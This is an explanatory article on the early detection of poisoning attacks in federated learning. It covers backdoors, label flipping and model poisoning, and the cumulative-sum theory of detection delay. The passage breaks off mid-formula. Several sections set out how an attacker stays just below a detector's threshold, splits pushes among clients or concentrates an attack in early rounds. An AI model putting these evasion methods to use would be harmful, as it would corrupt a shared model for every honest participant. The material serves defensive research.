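# Early detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning

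## How federated learning works and how a poisoned update spreads

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, cars, hospitals or banks train copies of the model on their own records and send back only the resulting changes to its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A central server combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for data such as photographs and typed messages, which are often private and too bulky to upload. By 2022, Google was using it to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank was using it to predict credit risk (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *FedRecover*).

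The server never receives the training data, so it cannot check what a participant has trained on. A malicious participant can therefore poison the model by sending an update that damages it for everyone. Early detection means finding and excluding such a participant within the first rounds of training. The aim is to keep what the honest participants' data contributes to the model usable, which is a separate problem from keeping that data private.

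### One round of training

The devices or institutions that hold the data are called clients, and the model they train together is the global model. In each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each of these clients trains the model on its local data, one small batch of examples at a time. For each batch, it computes which change to the parameters would reduce the model's errors and takes a small step in that direction. It often goes through its whole dataset several times. The client's update is the difference between the model it received and the model it ends up with. The server combines the updates into a new global model, which is the starting point for the next round.

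The combining rule of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, weights each update by its client's share of the data:

new global model = old global model + Σₖ (nₖ / n) × Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client holds, and n is the total for all clients in the round. A client with 600 examples counts twice as much as one with 300. (McMahan and colleagues write the rule as an average of the returned models, which comes to the same thing.)

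The averaging depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two small models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. Averaging the models produced a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either of them. The server therefore sends every selected client the same global model, which is also how one client's poison reaches all the others.

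Clients' datasets usually differ in content as well as size. For example, the photographs on one person's phone don't represent everyone's. Researchers call such data non-IID ("not independent and identically distributed"). Honest updates computed from non-IID data differ from one another, sometimes by a lot, which is much of the reason poisoned updates are hard to detect.

### Nine honest clients and one attacker

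In a example with ten clients that have equal amounts of data, nine train on honest data and each send an update of +1 for one parameter. The tenth is malicious and sends −9. The average is (9 × 1 − 9) / 10 = 0, so the malicious client cancels the other nine updates and the parameter doesn't change.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that whatever fixed, non-zero weights the server uses, an attacker who controls one client and knows the other updates can make the weighted sum take any value. The attacker works out the total needed for the desired result and subtracts what the other clients are sending. To move the parameter to −1 in the example, the malicious client would send −19. It could also lie about the size of its dataset. If it claims nine times as much data as each of the others, it gets half the total weight, and an ordinary-looking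 −1 is enough to hold the average at zero. For this reason, *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026), a defence for models that classify road conditions from car cameras, gives all accepted updates equal weight.

An attacker can do damage without sending extreme numbers, which are easy to spot. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, split a set of handwritten digits among ten machines and reversed the labels on one of them, so that a 0 was labeled 9, a 1 was labeled 8, and so on. That machine then trained normally and sent updates of moderate size. With plain averaging, the final accuracy of a small neural network fell from 94.3% to 77.3%.

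The damage grows with each round the attacker stays. Suppose the parameter in this example starts at 0 and should end at 10. After the poisoned first round it is still at 0 instead of 1, so every honest client starts the second round from 0. If the server excludes the attacker at this point, the nine honest clients move the parameter to 1 and training is one round late. If the attacker stays for ten rounds, the parameter is still at 0 after ninety honest updates. If the attacker sends −19 each round instead of −9, the parameter is at −10 after ten rounds, and the honest clients need another ten rounds to bring it back to 0.

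A poisoned update changes the model from which honest clients start training, but not their data, which the attacker cannot reach. This makes the honest clients' own updates less useful, because each update is a correction to the model the client received. When that model is damaged, part of the correction goes into undoing the damage.

When a model has a single parameter and a single right answer, the honest clients eventually reach that answer, and the attack only delays them. A neural network has millions of parameters and many places where training can settle, so recovery is not guaranteed. Some damage may also go uncorrected because the honest clients have no examples that would correct it, as when an attacker teaches the model to react to a pattern that never occurs in honest data.

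Excluding a malicious client does not remove the effects of the updates it already sent. *FedTrident* treats the poison left in the parameters after exclusion as a separate problem. An ordinary client's influence can also persist after it leaves. *Federated Unlearning* (2024), a survey of methods for removing a client's influence, includes a test with 500 clients in which one left at round 50 of 100. Through the last round, the model still performed better on that client's data than a model retrained without the client. The clients in that test held similar data, so the result may not carry over to non-IID data.

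### Kinds of attack

Attackers can corrupt an update in two places. In data poisoning, they alter the training data on the clients they control and let training run as prescribed. In model poisoning, they interfere with the training procedure or write the update themselves, as with the −9 above. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats and defences, uses the same division, though many attacks combine the two.

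Attacks also differ in purpose. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, while a targeted attack causes errors the attacker has chosen and leaves other behaviour intact, so it is harder to notice. The simplest kind of targeted attack is label flipping, in which the attacker relabels training examples of one class as another. In a test in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats. With 40% of the clients malicious, the final model recognised no dogs, yet its overall accuracy dropped only from 78.3% to 74.4%. With 10% malicious, the share of dogs it recognised fell by about 8 percentage points. A server that monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss either attack. Liu and Papadimitratos study a higher-stakes version, in which cars relabel uneven roads as smooth.

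A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output for inputs containing a chosen feature, called the trigger. In the standard method, described by Cao and colleagues, the attacker copies local training examples, adds the trigger to the copies (for example, a small patch in the corner of an image), relabels them with the desired output, trains on the mixture and multiplies the resulting update by a large factor before sending it. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 15 attacks against 17 defences. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a simple backdoor succeeded on 74.2% of triggered images, averaged over the defences, while accuracy on normal images was 69.7%, compared with 71.2% without an attack. They also describe a more durable backdoor, hidden in parameters that honest clients rarely change.

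Most of this research shares one threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. It assumes that the server is honest and that the attacker controls a minority of the clients, either fake ones or real ones taken over by malware. The attacker can send anything from these clients but cannot touch the other clients' data or training. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary widely. Blanchard and colleagues let the attacker see every honest update before choosing what to send, while the attackers in Tolpegin and colleagues' work can only edit their own labels. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) gives the usual limit on malicious clients as less than half. Some such limit is hard to avoid because most defences treat the majority's behaviour as honest.

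Malicious clients who are a minority overall can still be the majority in a particular round. Tolpegin and colleagues used 50 clients, of which 5 trained in each round. If the server picks those 5 at random and 5 of the 50 clients are malicious, the attackers outnumber the honest clients in about one round in 200. With 10 malicious clients, this happens in about one round in 20.

### Limiting outliers and excluding senders

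A server can defend against poisoned updates in two broad ways. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers, without deciding which clients are malicious. Detection identifies malicious clients so that the server can exclude them from later rounds. The two are easy to confuse because many systems discard suspicious updates each round. A client whose update is discarded can still send another in a later round.

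The median is the simplest robust rule. For each parameter, the server sorts the values it has received and takes the middle one. In the example, the median of nine +1s and one −9 is +1, so the attack has no effect. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one whole update. With n clients, of which the server assumes at most f are malicious, Krum scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, then selects the update with the lowest score. Here n is 10 and f is 1, so each score uses the seven nearest updates. Each honest update scores 0 and the attacker's scores 7 × 10² = 700. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so malicious clients must again be a minority.

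Both rules appear to lose nothing in this example only because the honest updates are identical. Suppose six honest clients send +1 and three send +5, because those three hold examples that the others lack. The honest average is 2.33. With the attacker's −9 included, the median is 1, and the three unusual clients have no effect on it. The plain average, attacker included, is 1.2, which is slightly closer to the honest average, but the attacker can move the plain average by any amount and cannot move the median here at all. Only excluding the attacker and averaging the rest gives 2.33.

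Experiments show the same drawback. In the digit test of Yin and colleagues, the median raised accuracy under attack from 77.3% to 87.4%, well below the 94.3% reached without an attack. In another handwritten-digit experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the median kept 91.9% accuracy on average under model poisoning when clients held similar data, and 52.3% when the data were non-IID. Robust aggregation can therefore waste much honest data, which is a large part of the argument for detection. However, detection requires the server to see individual updates, and secure aggregation, a form of cryptography that reveals only their sum, prevents this.

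### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate of a detector is the share of malicious clients that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it wrongly flags. Because honest clients are the majority, a low false positive rate can still mean many mistakes. Among 1,000 clients of which 100 are malicious, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 90 malicious clients and 45 honest ones, so a third of the clients it flags are honest. If the false positive rate is the same in every round and the detector's errors are independent, an honest client that takes part in 20 rounds has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once.

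For this reason, some systems wait for more evidence. *FedTrident* keeps a rating for each client, lowers it when an update looks poisoned, raises it when one looks clean, and excludes the client only when the rating falls to a set minimum. Waiting lengthens the detection delay, which is the number of rounds from the first poisoned update to the exclusion of its sender. When 5 of 50 clients train in each round, each client takes part about once every ten rounds. A rule that requires three suspicious updates therefore has an expected delay of about 20 rounds, even if it classifies every update correctly.

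### What early detection has to achieve

Detecting poisoning sooner can mean accepting more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends first on whether early poisoning does lasting harm. Tolpegin and colleagues found that a model could still reach good accuracy once early poisoning stopped. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), however, reports that after severe attacks, accuracy sometimes failed to recover even over several clean rounds. According to the theory of critical learning periods, a deficit during certain early phases of training permanently lowers final accuracy. If the model does recover from early damage, catching an attacker in round 5 instead of round 50 avoids wasted work but perhaps has little other benefit.

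The server also has to be able to recognise an attacker that early. Cao and colleagues point out that detectors need enough updates to identify malicious clients with confidence, and that these clients have often poisoned the model by then. *GShield* (2025) starts with "safe rounds", in which the server sorts the updates into two groups, presumes the larger one is honest and records how similar its members are. The server compares new updates with that record only after these rounds, so an attacker who is active from the first round may help set the standard.

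Wrongly excluding a client permanently removes its data from training. Among honest clients, those with unusual data are the most likely to look suspicious, and the remaining clients may be unable to replace that data.

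## What theory says about damage done before detection

Statisticians studied the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms long before federated learning existed, partly for quality control in factories. Their results limit how fast any detector can be, and simple arithmetic on that limit gives the damage an attacker can do before detection.

### Detection delay and false alarms

The basic tool is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. The server gives each update a score, which is the logarithm of how much more probable that update is under an attack than in normal training. Honest updates score below zero on average and poisoned ones above zero. The server adds up the scores and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative:

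new total = max(0, old total + score)

The server raises an alarm when the total reaches a set threshold. Because of the reset, a client can't use a long honest record to offset later malicious behavior.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between quick detection and false alarms with simulated noise of standard deviation 1, whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The shift is too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the test raised the alarm 60 observations after the change, but lowering the threshold to 1 led to a false alarm at observation 112.

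When false alarms are rare, no test can guarantee an average delay shorter than about |ln α| / D observations, where α is the false alarm rate per observation and D is the average score of a poisoned update. CUSUM achieves this delay. If honest updates follow a bell curve with standard deviation s and the attack shifts them by d, then D = d²/(2s²), and the delay is about 2 × |ln α| × (s/d)².

Making false alarms rarer therefore adds fairly little delay. Suppose every client takes part in every round and the attacker's shift equals the noise (d = s). The delay is about 14 rounds if each client is allowed one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, and about 28 if each is allowed one per million. A server with 1,000 clients needs something like the stricter setting, since under the looser one it would wrongly flag about one honest client per round. Weak attacks take much longer to catch. If the attacker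 reduces its shift to 0.3s, the delay at the stricter setting rises from 28 rounds to about 307.

### How far an attacker can push before detection

The server can compute the CUSUM score only if it knows the size of the attack in advance, but a simpler test doesn't require this. Suppose a malicious client pushes one parameter by d in every round, while honest updates vary by random noise with standard deviation s. The server keeps a running total of each client's deviations from the norm. After t rounds, noise moves an honest client's total by only about s·√t, because random deviations partly cancel out, while the attacker's pushes add up to d·t. The server flags any total above z·s·√t, where a higher z means fewer false alarms.

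Leaving aside noise in the attacker's own total, the server flags the attacker when d·t = z·s·√t, which gives

t = (z·s/d)²

By the time the attack is detected, the accumulated push is d·t = z²s²/d, so halving the push per round doubles the damage. The table shows results for a 200-round run with z = 3 and s = 1.

| Push per round | Rounds until detection | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
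| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.2 | not within 200 | 40 |
| 0.1 | not within 200 | 20 |

The largest total push that escapes detection in T rounds is z·s·√T, or about 42 for 200 rounds. The server catches strong attacks early and may never catch weak ones, but even an attacker it never catches can do only limited damage. The limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds allow only twice the push.

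An attacker who knows the threshold can push by almost 3 in the first round and by less in each later round, always staying just below the threshold. By round 50, it can have used half of its 200-round allowance. This test is therefore most permissive in the early rounds, when the server has the least evidence.

Attackers can also push further by splitting the attack among several clients, because each malicious client has its own allowance. One client that takes part 200 times can push by 42, while twenty clients that take part ten times each can push by about 9.5 apiece, or 190 together.

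Rare participation also slows detection. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) derives the number of updates a server needs from one client to detect poisoning. As in the simple model, this number grows with (s/d)². With a 5% false positive rate and a 90% true positive rate, the formula gives 11 updates for a push equal to the noise and 117 for a push of 0.3 times the noise. If the client takes part in one round out of ten, the server must wait roughly 110 or 1,170 rounds. The client's poisoned updates are just as rare, so its total push before detection doesn't grow, but a training run may end before the server has enough evidence. Behfar and Mortier propose training several copies of the model on different random groups of clients and looking for copies that diverge.

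### What the simple model leaves out

In this model, the server monitors a single known parameter, but in practice it has to monitor all of them. If p parameters are equally noisy, the typical length of an honest client's total is s√(p·t) instead of s√t. With 10,000 parameters, 100 times as much noise conceals the attack, unless the server finds a better test than overall length.

The server is also assumed to know the noise level, s. If it has to estimate s from the updates it receives, malicious clients can send erratic updates to inflate the estimate. An estimate of twice the true value doubles the push that escapes detection and makes detection take four times as long.

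Finally, the model leaves out the correcting effect of honest training. If honest clients undo 5% of the accumulated push in each round, an attacker who adds 0.2 per round reaches a plateau at 0.2 / 0.05 = 4, instead of 40 after 200 rounds. The totals in the table therefore probably overstate the damage to ordinary accuracy. They are more realistic for a backdoor, which honest training may not correct.

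*Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Wu, 2025) develops a cumulative-sum alarm for training in which clients average their models with their neighbours' instead of through a server. The threshold is set by simulating how the averaged model would vary if every client were honest. In the paper's test, half of ten clients turned malicious midway through a run of 500 training steps. The alarm went off in 4.6% of runs without an attack, 17% with the weakest attack, 97% with an attack twice as strong, and all runs with an attack six times as strong as the weakest. The average delay was about 162 steps (eight rounds) at twice the weakest strength and 85 steps (four rounds) at six times. The delay fell less than the simple model predicts, probably because the averaged model drifts only gradually after an attack begins.

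In another test of the alarm, on handwritten digits, three of five clients flipped labels from step 50. The alarm went off in 90% of runs, at step 96 on average, about nine rounds after the attack began. It detects that an attack has started but doesn't identify which client is responsible. Like GShield, it also relies on a clean warm-up phase, so an attacker active from the first round may leave no change to detect.

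### Guarantees for filters that use history

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) presents a training method based on running totals and proves how well it works. ("Byzantine" is the computer science term for participants who may send anything.) In each round, every client sends a gradient, the direction in parameter space in which its error rises fastest. The server adds up each client's gradients from the start of training and finds a total close to more than half of the others. It permanently excludes any client whose total differs from this one by more than a threshold, which grows with the square root of the planned number of rounds.

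An attacker's gradients could cancel out in that total and still do harm if each were sent at a damaging moment. The server therefore keeps another total for each client, weighting every gradient by how far the model has moved from its starting point. It also excludes any client that sends an extreme gradient in a single round.

The proof assumes that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is convex, meaning that it has a single valley. It also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, that the noise in an honest gradient never exceeds a known length V, and that fewer than half the clients are malicious. The attackers may see everything and work together. Under these conditions, the server is very unlikely to exclude any honest client, and the accumulated error from undetected attackers grows no faster than √T. Apart from constants and logarithms,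 the number of rounds needed to bring the model's error within ε of the minimum is

1/ε + 1/(ε²m) + α²/ε²

where m is the number of clients and α is now the malicious fraction. Training without attackers already costs the first two terms, and the attack adds α²/ε². Alistarh and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid this extra cost.

The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much of the honest clients' work an attack wastes. With 100 clients, of which 10 are malicious, α² and 1/m are both 0.01. When the 1/ε term is small, the attack roughly doubles the number of rounds, so honest clients do twice the work for the same model. With 30 malicious clients, they do about ten times the work.

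The guarantee's constants are too loose to protect short runs. With 10 clients, 200 rounds and a permitted failure probability of 5%, the threshold is about 207V, so an attacker could push by V in all 200 rounds without being removed. The guarantee is mainly useful for showing how damage grows over long runs.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to non-convex losses, which neural networks have. Its method, SafeguardSGD, keeps two running totals per client, over a short and a longer window of rounds, and again excludes outliers permanently. The assumptions about data, noise and the honest majority are similar. Making the gradient smaller than ε takes a number of rounds proportional to (α² + 1/m)/ε⁴, so the attack multiplies the number of rounds by the same factor as before.

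Each time the totals restart, a patient attacker can again push up to the detection limit without being caught. In the simple model, the undetected push adds up to 85 over four windows of 50 rounds, compared with 42 over the same 200 rounds without restarts. Allen-Zhu and colleagues set the window lengths according to the size of the training steps so that their bound still holds.

In their main theorem, the model reaches an approximate local minimum, a point where small changes to the parameters bring little or no improvement. A neural network has many such points, some better than others, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model reaches one as good as it would have without the attack. So an early attacker could still cause lasting harm, as the theory of critical learning periods would predict.

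These bounds apply to training loss, and a model with low training loss can still do worse on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) theoretically analyzes performance on new data and finds that arbitrary malicious updates harm it more than poisoned training data does.

### Why rules without memory fail

Krum and the median use only the current round's updates. In the simple model, a server without memory of earlier rounds can flag a client only when a single push exceeds z·s, which is 3 in the example. An attacker that stays just below 3 in every round accumulates a total push of almost 600 over 200 rounds, compared with 42 against a server that keeps totals.

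In quality control, a Shewhart chart tests one observation at a time. Xie and colleagues note that it has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. Checking each round separately is therefore a good defence against sudden, strong attacks, but it discards the evidence from earlier rounds that would expose a slow one.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that the problem affects every rule of this kind. Their theorem covers any method whose result stays the same when someone shuffles the clients' names separately in each round. The median, Krum and all other rules without memory have this property. For any such method, there is a convex training problem on which the error stays at least on the order of

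δσ²/μ

however long training lasts. Here δ is the malicious fraction, σ² is the variance of the honest noise, and μ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the best solution. A small μ means that honest training pulls the model back only weakly, and the possible error is then large. The proof needs a minimum number of malicious clients, about 25 for a run of 200 rounds.

The attackers succeed by making changes small enough to look like ordinary variation in any one round. Detecting them would require comparing each client's updates across rounds. PoisonedFL, a 2025 attack, also relies on small changes that stay consistent over time.

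Karimireddy and colleagues tested the weakness by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious. An attack called "a little is enough", which hides small changes within the spread of honest updates, clearly lowered the classifier's accuracy under every memoryless aggregation rule they tried.

Their remedy is momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients:

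new average = (1 − β) × current gradient + β × old average

With β = 0.9, the momentum average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Random noise largely cancels out, and its variance falls to a tenth or less. An attacker's consistent push in one direction doesn't cancel, so it stands out and a robust aggregation rule can limit it. With a suitable rule, the error tends to zero as training continues. In the experiments, momentum generally improved all the aggregation rules.

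Momentum has the advantage that the server never has to exclude a client. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal "a decision of high risk". But leaving attackers in can slow training. In their bound, the number of rounds grows with δ + 1/n, where δ is the fraction of clients that are attackers and n is the number of clients, while for SafeguardSGD it grows with δ² + 1/n. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, these terms are 0.11 and 0.02, a ratio of 5.5. The comparison ignores constants, and SafeguardSGD makes stronger assumptions about noise, so the ratio only roughly indicates how many rounds exclusion can save.

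Information from earlier rounds helps only if the same clients stay malicious. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the impossibility result applies to every method, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot keep returning under new names. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) instead has clients compute several gradients within one round and average them. Averaging reduces the noise without relying on earlier rounds, so the method tolerates attackers that switch identities between rounds, but it requires more computation per round.

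### When honest clients have different data

The guarantees above assume that all honest clients draw from the same data. With non-IID data, an honest client may deviate in the same direction every round because its data differ, and averaging doesn't remove this deviation. In the simple model, an honest client with a steady deviation of 0.3 accumulates the same total as an attacker pushing by 0.3, so the server excludes the honest client after 100 rounds.

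The server can avoid this by allowing every client a deviation of g per round on top of the allowance for noise. The largest total push that escapes detection then becomes g·T + z·s·√T. With g = 0.3 and 200 rounds, it rises from 42 to 102, and in longer runs it grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The server also needs about 18 rounds instead of 9 to catch an attacker that pushes by 1 per round.

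Recent theory confirms that this problem is more than a weakness of the simple model. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, measure the differences between honest clients with two numbers, G and B. They assume that the average squared difference between one client's gradient and the honest average is at most

G² + B² × (length of the honest average gradient)²

A third number, κ, measures the inaccuracy of the aggregation rule, and it cannot be smaller than b/(n − 2b) when b of n clients are malicious. If κB² is small enough, training with a robust rule approaches an error of order

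κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²)

With momentum, σ² drops out of this formula but G² remains. Ruan and colleagues proved that, for the worst rule with a given κ, further training cannot remove the G² term.

The B² term, which grows with the size of the gradient, may matter most for early detection. Gradients tend to be large at the start of training, so the assumption allows honest clients to differ most in the first rounds, when early detection has to identify outliers.

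*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) reports a similar limit for Muon, a training method that transforms momentum before using it. If clients' data differ by a fixed amount, the bound includes an error term that adjusting the step size or the momentum alone cannot remove.

Better detection cannot remove all of the error either. Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier result by Allouah and colleagues that applies to distributed methods in general, not just to one type of aggregation rule. When B = 0, the smallest error that a method can guarantee is of order G² × b/(n − 2b), or G²/8 with one attacker among ten clients. A malicious client can behave exactly like an honest client with unusual data, and then the server has no evidence against it, however long it waits.

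Ruan and colleagues also ran experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious. They compared robust rules with an average over the honest clients only, which is what a perfect detector would achieve from the first round. Without an attack, momentum brought the robust rules close to this ideal when clients had similar data and noisy gradients, but it made almost no difference when they had very different data and little noise, and a gap remained. Under label flipping and two other attacks, momentum helped in every case but never closed the gap.

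## Experiments that vary when the attack takes place

Theory does not settle whether poisoning in the first rounds lowers the quality of the finished model or whether later honest training repairs the damage. Experiments that vary when training is disrupted seem to conflict. In some, early disruption permanently lowered accuracy. In others, the model recovered from early poisoning, and attacks near the end did most of the harm. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of damage and in how long the model had to recover.

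### Too little data at the start

The idea of a critical learning period comes from biology. An animal deprived of a sense early in life may never fully develop the skills that depend on it. Neural networks show a similar effect. When researchers trained them on blurred images first and sharp ones later, their final accuracy stayed lower no matter how long training continued.

Yan, Wang and Li (2021), in *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, looked for this effect in federated learning. Sixty-four clients shared the CIFAR-10 photographs, and in each round the server picked 12 clients to train ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network. Each client first trained on only part of its data (30% in one version), then switched to all of it at a chosen round. If the switch came later than about round 20, the final model was much less accurate than one trained on all the data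 from the start. This happened whether the clients' data were similar or non-IID. In further tests, which included a smaller network, the latest round at which clients could switch without this loss of accuracy was between 20 and 50.

The training schedule could have caused this. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell by 3% per round in the main experiment. Rounds after round 20 account for 54% of the sum of all rounds' learning rates, and rounds after round 75 account for only 10%. A model that starts badly may therefore not get enough large steps later to recover. Yan, Wang and Li repeated the experiment with constant learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 and still found reduced final accuracy, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

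In the reverse experiment, all clients took part during the critical period and only 60% afterwards. The final model was about as accurate as when all clients took part throughout. The same was true when clients cut back to 25% of their data after the critical period. Honest data thus seem to matter most early in training. Early detection could therefore prevent harm in the most important rounds, but wrongly excluding an honest client in those rounds would also do more harm than excluding one later.

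Every client in this experiment had less data for a while, but none sent harmful updates. An attacker who controls a tenth of the clients pushes the model in a wrong direction while the other clients keep all their data. That is a different kind of damage, and it could be easier or harder to repair. The experiment shows that a federated model can fail to recover from a bad start, but it doesn't show that poisoning causes such a start. Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *DeFL* (2023), nevertheless built a defence around critical learning periods.

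### An attack concentrated in the early rounds

Yan, Wang and colleagues tested the idea with actual poisoning attacks in *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods* (2024). They changed existing untargeted attacks only in the number of malicious clients that send poisoned updates. The attacker doubles this number during the critical period and halves it for the rest of training. If the critical period is less than a third of training, the average number of malicious clients is lower than in the original attack. Even so, in the most extreme case, accuracy fell 6.85 times as much as under the original attack.

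The typical gain from timing the attack was smaller. Yan and colleagues also tested the strongest attack with and without the change in timing, on non-IID data and with attackers who didn't know the honest updates. On CIFAR-10, with AlexNet (an older image network) and a variant of Krum that keeps several updates, changing the timing raised the loss of accuracy from 12.0 to 26.5 percentage points. Across six combinations of data and model and five aggregation rules, the timed attack did 1.2 to 2.6 times as much damage. The gains were smallest in predicting characters in Shakespeare's works and largest on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

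This is the best evidence that attackers gain from striking early, but it doesn't show that early damage lasts. The attack continues at half strength until the end, so the final loss of accuracy includes both the remaining early damage and the damage done later. The model might recover if the server excluded the attackers after the critical period.

Concentrating the attack may also help the attacker at any stage of training. Yan and colleagues report that, in the AlexNet setting, raising the malicious share of clients from 10% to 25% made four existing attacks 2.7 to 4.2 times as damaging. The damage grew faster than the number of attackers, perhaps because robust aggregation tolerates a few outliers but fails when there are many. An attacker with a fixed budget would then do better to use it in bursts, whether early or late. Moving the heavy phase to the end of training would show how much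 of the gain comes from timing.

### Poisoning that stops partway

Tolpegin and colleagues tested what happens when an attack ends. They used the label-flipping set-up described earlier, with 10% of the clients malicious and similar data on every client. Training lasted 200 rounds, and the malicious clients took part either only before round 75 or only from then on. The researchers chose round 75 because accuracy was improving more slowly by that point.

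The early attack lowered the recall of the attacked class, which is the share of its images that the model classifies correctly. Recall recovered quickly after round 75 and by the end was roughly the same as without an attack. A few CIFAR-10 runs took another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level.

Late attacks could damage the final model, but this depended largely on whether any malicious clients trained in the last round. When at least one did, recall of the attacked class was 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when none did. These are averages over three pairs of classes per dataset. The worst case was coats relabelled as shirts, where recall fell from 89.6% to 51.5%. If 5 of 50 clients are malicious and 5 are picked at random for the last round, the chance of picking at least one malicious client is 42%.

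The damage from late poisoning was also short-lived. Recall could fall by 40 to 60 points when a round included three or four more malicious clients than the one before, and it rose by similar amounts when they dropped out. Honest training therefore repaired both early and late damage, but the late attackers were still sending poisoned updates when training stopped. Against this attack, a server that excludes the malicious clients at any time before the final rounds gets nearly the same final model as one that excludes them in round 5, though it may need more rounds to reach it.

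Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, report a similar result from a harsher test. They poisoned one class of CIFAR-10 in either the first 120 or the last 60 of 200 rounds. Only 10% of clients were malicious, but they made themselves available so often that each update the server collected had a 60% to 90% chance of coming from one of them. The model still recovered during the 80 clean rounds after the early attack. The late attack, with half as many poisoned rounds, did more harm to the final model. This is not independent confirmation, because Ling Liu is an author of both papers.

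Wei and colleagues explain the difference partly by catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something else. Here it helps the defence, because the model loses what it learned from the poisoned updates. They also found that honest updates shrink as training progresses, while poisoned ones stay about the same size. In the earlier example with nine honest clients and one attacker, suppose the attacker always sends −1. When honest clients send +1, the average is +0.8, and the attack only slows training. When they send +0.1, the average is −0.01, and training starts to reverse.

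In another of their experiments, however, the attack came in later rounds, and its effects lasted for 30 to 50 rounds after it ended. An attacker who stops 20 rounds before training ends can therefore still damage the final model.

In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) trained eight types of model on handwritten digits for only 10 rounds, with a quarter of the clients malicious. The attack ran in all rounds, the middle 30% or the last 30%. They did not test an attack limited to the early rounds, but the model had three or four clean rounds to recover after the middle attack. The table shows the final accuracy of four of the models.

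| Model and attack | No attack | All rounds | Middle rounds | Last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, label flipping | 94.5% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 75.6% |
| Convolutional network, model poisoning | 94.5% | 9.8% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron, model poisoning | 94.6% | 71.3% | 83.9% | 70.6% |
| Logistic regression, model poisoning | 86.8% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| Linear support vector classifier, model poisoning | 90.0% | 43.6% | 90.0% | 45.8% |

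Under label flipping, the convolutional network (a standard design for images) recovered almost completely from the attack in the middle of training. In the model-poisoning attack, malicious clients sent large updates that pulled the global model towards one with random parameters. The convolutional network's final accuracy was then little better than the 10% expected from guessing, even though the attack had stopped. Mapakshi and colleagues conclude that models can recover from earlier attacks, but this result shows that they sometimes don't, at least within a few rounds.

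The linear support vector classifier, a simpler model whose loss has a single minimum, returned exactly to its normal accuracy. Logistic regression also has a loss with a single minimum, but its accuracy was still far below normal, probably because training ended before it could recover. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, flipping labels in every round harmed the convolutional network less than flipping them only in the last rounds, and it's hard to see why it would.

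### Why some damage persists

In all these experiments, honest training either repaired the damage or ended before it could. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) found a reason why some damage can persist even when honest training continues. It studied a targeted attack that makes the model misclassify a few chosen images. The server picked 10 clients per round, and in about one round in ten, 5 of them were malicious. Neither the median nor the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, removed the effect on a single chosen image within ten clean rounds. With ten chosen images, the median needed five to eight rounds.

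To explain this, Sun and colleagues estimate how the damage changes from one round to the next when only honest clients take part. For a single parameter, their estimate comes to

damage after the round = (1 − ηh)ᵏ × damage before the round

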